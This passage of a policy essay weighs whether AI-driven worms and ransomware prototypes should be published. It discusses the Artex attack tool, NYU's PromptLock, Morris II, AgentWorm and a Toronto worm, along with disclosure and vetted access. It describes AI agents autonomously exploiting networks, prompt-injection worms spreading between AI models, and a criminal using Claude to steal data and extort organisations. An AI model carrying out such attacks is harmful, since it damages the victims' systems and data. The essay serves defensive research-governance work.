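The argument has some support. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* describes a criminal who used Anthropic's Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2025, the same month a security company came across a university's prototype of AI-driven extortion software, so the criminal evidently acted without waiting for the university's work.

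Some attackers will very likely succeed without help. But people who make this argument tend to confuse that with the claim that everyone who would use the published code could have managed without it, and the attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that some could not have.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarises a 24 November post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software "originally designed for red teaming" with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The software also makes a lot of noise on a network, so defenders can detect it, though the NCSC warns that this may change if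 later versions put stealth first.

The NCSC says that the tools these AI agents use offer nothing that a typical attacker could not already get, but that the software still gives attackers "an uplift in capability". The software works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run, so it can make a laborious attack easy. Publishing a worm could therefore do harm even if the worm uses only known methods.

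The software also seems to reduce the skill an attacker needs. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attacker named the target and gave very basic instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

Many attackers did succeed, but they used tools that somebody else had published. The most prominent, Artex, is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a developer publishes working code. It is a red-teaming program, not a worm, because people still choose its targets. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that its developer put it on GitHub in August 2026. On 8 October he complained that malicious people were abusing it, and he eventually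 took it down. By then other people had made copies, modified versions and a commercial version, all of which remained available. The FBI says that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which dates the release to July instead of August, cites a search for Artex control panels visible on the internet. The search found 8,427 between June and late November, and 90% first appeared after the developer removed the code. Some belong to researchers and red teams, so this is not a count of attackers. But removing the code clearly did not stop new people from installing it.

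A publication rule for the whole field has to allow for the combined effect of everybody publishing. Defenders of publication could argue that Artex itself hardly mattered. The NCSC named five similar programs and remarked that "different tools come and go", so attackers without Artex might have picked another. Johnson also quotes analysts who see hackers increasingly writing their own software for each attack. Perhaps no single release made much difference, but every developer can truthfully say so, and together they have given attackers plenty of choice. Risks add up in the same way when many laboratories each accept a small chance of escape.

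### Whether defence speeds up more than attack

Even if attackers would eventually build the same worm, publication may let them have it sooner. This is worthwhile only if defenders gain more time than attackers do. The figures in this table are made up, but they show how the comparison works:

| What researchers publish | Attackers ready after | Defenders ready after | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
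| Nothing | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| A warning without code | 10 months | 13 months | 3 months |
| Working code | 1 month | 9 months | 8 months |

Publishing the code speeds up defence by nine months, more than the warning does, but it also speeds up attacks by 11 months, so people are exposed for longer.

The number of attackers matters as well. Suppose five groups could build the worm unaided and 200 could run the published code. Without publication, the five groups would have six months each, or 30 group-months of danger. With publication, the 200 groups would have eight months each, or 1,600 group-months. Even if publishing the code cut the exposure to one month, the total would be 200 group-months. These totals don't measure harm, because a skilled group can do more damage than an unskilled one, but they show why it isn't enough to say that somebody would have built the worm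 anyway.

There is little evidence on timing. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry within 24 hours after a working demonstration was published. Sophos, a security company, picked a striking case, so 24 hours is probably not typical, but it shows how little time owners can have to respond. ThreatRoundup reports that people abused Artex within weeks of its release.

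Defenders are slower because their work is harder to automate. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the view of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He reasons that an attack either works or it doesn't, which suits an automated system that learns from results, while defence has no such clear measure of success. Defence also takes place on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each step.

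AI does help defenders find and repair flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the project behind the core of the Linux operating system repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. In the same article, published on 3 November, Martin said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two reports cover slightly different things, but concluding from the first that defenders were winning would have been a mistake.

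We need a comparison of the same attack with and without publication, and none of this evidence provides one. My best guess is that code usually helps attackers sooner, while the effect of a description depends on whether owners have a defence ready. OpenClaw's owners could stop AgentWorm by switching on one setting, so they could benefit from a detailed paper the day they read it, but the owner of a company network may need a year to follow the Toronto team's advice. The case for publishing details is therefore stronger for AgentWorm than for the Toronto worm.

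### PromptLock, a prototype mistaken for crime

Researchers can also lose control of their code before they decide what to publish. In late August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's files so that its makers can demand money. The program came from VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files for malware, and ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

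The prototype came from a team at New York University (NYU). Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it during final testing. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* says that they had not clearly marked it as academic work. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of the prototype's origin two days after making its announcement.

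Accounts differ on how badly ESET was mistaken. According to iTnews, ESET thought the files were functional ransomware from malicious actors. But ESET's original announcement, which Zawya carried, described PromptLock as a proof of concept, and Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) notes that the company had not seen it in any real attack. ESET seems to have assessed the program fairly accurately but misjudged its origin. News outlets still reported its warning as the discovery of criminal malware, and Infosecurity Magazine had to add a correction explaining that PromptLock came from a university. ESET also corrected its own posts, but maintained that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

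The mistake probably did little direct harm, because PromptLock was not a worm and, according to iTnews, didn't work outside the laboratory. But a similar mistake with a worm could be much more serious, and this one would have been easy to avoid.

A label in the file, with the university's name and a contact address, would have let ESET settle the matter with one email. Criminals can copy labels, so the university could also record a digital fingerprint of each prototype, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A security company could then ask the university whether a suspicious program's fingerprint matches one on record. If the program carries the label but its fingerprint doesn't match, defenders should treat it as a real attack.

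Custody was the more serious failure. Raz said that the team was withholding many of its scripts and other materials because attackers might use them. Yet it had already put the program on a service where an outside company could find and analyse it. Uploading a prototype to any outside service should count as sharing it, and need the same approval. A team that wants to know whether antivirus companies would catch its program can send it to them privately and explain what it is. (None of the major antivirus products had recognised PromptLock, according to Raz. The companies would certainly have wanted to know that, but it was also a reason to be more careful with the file.)

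Raz called the discovery "a stroke of luck" because people began talking about defences. He thought it was covered so widely partly because reports presented the program as a real threat at large, so the benefit depended partly on a false belief. The benefit was also accidental, as Cornell's commission said of the awareness the Morris worm created. If researchers start to see being mistaken for criminals as good publicity, they will have a reason not to label their work clearly.

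A false alarm also uses up defenders' time, can make them slower to believe the next warning, and can distort the evidence. For example, the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry titled *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). The entry correctly says that nobody deployed the program maliciously, but someone who only counted entries would treat a demonstration as evidence of a real attack. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* avoids this mistake by relying on attacks that criminals had carried out with AI.

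An unlabelled prototype would cause more alarm today. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) describes how the FBI's warning about Artex in November 2026 coincided with outages at Microsoft, several large American banks and the US aviation authority. Officials had linked none of them to Artex. If a security company had found a university's stray worm that week, people could easily have blamed it for all the outages.

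### What worm researchers have released

Spafford's 1988 analysis of the Morris worm described its parts in detail but included almost no source code, because he was worried about how poorly protected many Internet hosts still were. His worry was reasonable, since some vendors were slow to supply repairs.

Spafford's refusal to release a readable version of the program kept that version from people who couldn't produce their own, and they had the most to gain from it. The refusal could not keep the program from experts, because other people had reconstructed it independently. Spafford also gave administrators the explanation they needed of what had happened to their machines.

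Cohen and colleagues made the opposite choice with Morris II, publishing their code and data as well as a filter. Unlike Spafford, they had no outbreak to explain, because they had created the attack themselves. But their worm ran against an email assistant they had written, so the code was not a ready-made attack on a particular company's product. Publishing it also let other researchers repeat the experiment and look for worms that the filter missed. The release was reasonable in 2024, but it would be riskier now that tens of thousands of people run agents like OpenClaw, because an attacker who adapted the worm's message could send it to many more agents.

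The Toronto team released much less. It put its discussion of dual-use risks before the paper's introduction and withheld the code, the model's name, the tools the worm could use and the structure that guided its reasoning. Since the software around the model mattered so much, withholding its design probably protects more than withholding the model's name. The paper does identify the weaknesses the worm exploited, but these were already public, and owners can check their own machines for them.

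Guan and colleagues promised to make the test network freely available and to document their containment "upon publication". They presumably meant the peer-reviewed version, because the preprint was already online. They also said that the University of Toronto was setting up a process for qualified researchers to request the worm itself for defensive work, subject to vetting and an agreement on its use. This process did not yet exist in June 2026, and the ethics statement includes no opening date or criteria for who qualifies.

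| Attack | Description | Working code |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, as Spafford analysed it | Detailed | Almost none printed |
| Morris II | Detailed | Public, with a filter |
| AgentWorm | Some parts withheld | A minimal version public, further release to follow repairs |
| PromptLock | Some materials withheld | Uploaded to VirusTotal during testing |
| Toronto worm | Design details withheld | Team only in June 2026, vetted access planned |

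In these cases, the researchers' caution depended only partly on how dangerous their code was. The Toronto worm, which can look for new ways into a machine, rightly has the tightest restrictions. PromptLock's makers also meant to be careful, but the program got out because nobody treated uploading it as a release.

### When no single company can fix the problem

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company prepares a repair, and both publish once the repair is available or an agreed deadline, often 90 days, has passed. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers while owners of affected systems have no protection, and the deadline stops the company from ignoring the report.

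AgentWorm suits this arrangement fairly well, because OpenClaw's developers can change the program and its default settings. But a repair protects nobody until people install it, and OpenClaw's owners had mostly ignored the protection they already had. It may therefore be too early to publish everything on the day the developers finish a repair.

Morris II is a harder case. Cohen and colleagues reported it to three companies but attributed the problem to the way developers connect models to email and stored messages. OpenAI and Google could improve their own products, but they couldn't redesign every assistant other developers had built.

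Coordinated disclosure hardly works for the Toronto worm because there is no single flaw to report. Only the owners of vulnerable networks can act, and telling all of them would amount to telling the public.

The team instead told several Canadian government bodies and invited other governments to get in touch. This was better than telling nobody, but other governments had to hear about the worm before they could ask, and by then attackers could have heard too. It would be fairer to brief the computer emergency response teams that many countries now have, modelled on the one set up after the 1988 worm, and let them warn hospitals and other owners of exposed systems at the same time. Security companies should also have time to prepare ways of detecting the worm. With so many recipients, the secret might not last long, so the briefings should include advice and signs of infection but no code.

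When no repair is expected, researchers also have no natural date for releasing the details they have withheld. The board that approved the H5N1 papers in 2012 had the same difficulty. A fixed delay may achieve nothing, and if researchers wait until every network is safe, they will never release the details. It would be better to tie the release to an observable event, such as an independent test showing that a common defence stops the worm. The team should also set a date to review the decision in case nobody runs that test, since a temporary restriction can otherwise easily become permanent.

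### Checking a result that outsiders can't see

Withholding code makes a result harder to check. Any reader can find the Toronto paper's mistake about the share of the network the worm took over, because the team published both numbers behind it. A mistake in the worm's software, or in the help it received, would be much harder to find.

Secrecy can hide exaggeration as well as honest error. Researchers and companies get more attention for frightening results, and saying that a result is too dangerous to share makes it more frightening while preventing anyone from testing it. The Toronto team doesn't deserve this suspicion, given how many of its own failures it reported, but a rule has to work for less scrupulous teams too.

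Secrecy can also hide evidence that a defense works. If outsiders could run the Toronto worm on a divided network and it failed to spread, companies would have better evidence that dividing their own networks is worth the cost. PromptLock's accidental exposure had a similar benefit, because ESET's analysts examined the program without relying on its makers' description.

Trusted replication is the best remedy. Somebody other than the authors would choose an outside group to visit the laboratory, read the code there and run the worm on a network of the group's own design. The code would never leave the building. Using a new network would show whether the result depended on FakeCorp, the original network. Repeating the experiment on FakeCorp would mostly check that the team had counted correctly.

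As a rough calculation, suppose that one secret result in five is seriously exaggerated, and that replication by visitors would confirm 95% of sound results but only 20% of exaggerated ones. Out of 100 results, it would confirm 76 sound ones and four exaggerated ones, so a reader's doubt about a confirmed result should fall from 20% to 5%. This works only if the visitors are free to publish failed replications.

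Replication from the published description would be a bad substitute for vetted access to the code, because an independent team would have to build a second worm. Opening the Toronto test network while withholding the worm could have the same effect, since researchers would need something to attack the network with to test a defence. The plan for vetted access therefore matters for safety as well as for checking the result.

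Many researchers would not need the code. They could send their defences to the team, which would install them on the test network, run the worm and report how many machines it reached. The team would have to publish every result, including those that made its worm look weak. This service would be slow and would give the team a good deal of power over its critics, but there would be only one copy of the code.

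Staged release means publishing the results first and more of the details later, as defences improve. It makes sense to publish too little at first, because researchers can always add more, while Artex's developer found that he could not take his code back. The drawback is that a team could quietly change its code or records before releasing them. The team can rule this out by publishing digital fingerprints of both with the paper. The fingerprints reveal nothing about how the worm works, but anyone who later receives the files can use them to check that the files are the originals.

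### Who decides, and who is shut out

Authors currently decide for themselves what to leave out. Guan and colleagues recommend common criteria, drawing on dual-use review in biology and on coordinated disclosure. Sensible criteria would weigh how much work a detail would save an attacker against how much a reader needs it to judge the main claim. Papers should leave out features that hide a worm, because these would save an attacker a lot of work and readers have little need of them. Papers should always report the number of runs, the excluded runs, the missing defences and any help the worm received, because readers need these details to judge the claim and attackers would gain little from them.

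Some details would help both attackers and readers who want to judge the result. A full list of the Toronto worm's tools would help an attacker, but it would also show how much of the work the model did by itself. In such cases, the paper could describe the details in general terms, and independent reviewers could read the full version in confidence. The authors shouldn't make the final decision about what to withhold, because the details they most want to hide may be the ones that make their result less impressive.

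Decisions about access are even more sensitive because they involve judging people. A university that vets requests for its own researchers' worm has a stake in how their research looks. It may be more willing to share the code with colleagues who admire the work than with sceptics who want to show that it is overblown, though the sceptics' tests would be more informative.

Nationality is another likely problem. Researchers in China carried out the Fudan trials and helped build AgentWorm, so they are well qualified to test the Toronto result. But a Canadian university seems very unlikely to send them a working worm, especially one from a project supported by a defence research agency. Independent researchers and people at small universities may also struggle to look qualified, as would most British security workers under their government's proposed accreditation rule. A small circle of well-connected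 institutions could end up checking one another's work.

Every extra copy of the code adds to the risk of a leak, so some people will have to be refused access. To make this fairer, the outside panel that approves the most dangerous experiments could also decide who may have the code. It could publish how many requests it refuses and why, and allow appeals.

The panel should judge what an applicant wants to do with the worm and how they would store it, and give much less weight to where they work. A researcher at an unknown college who wants to test a filter may need only the testing service, which they can use at almost no risk. A famous laboratory that wants its own copy of the source code is asking for far more, and should have to explain why the service wouldn't be enough.
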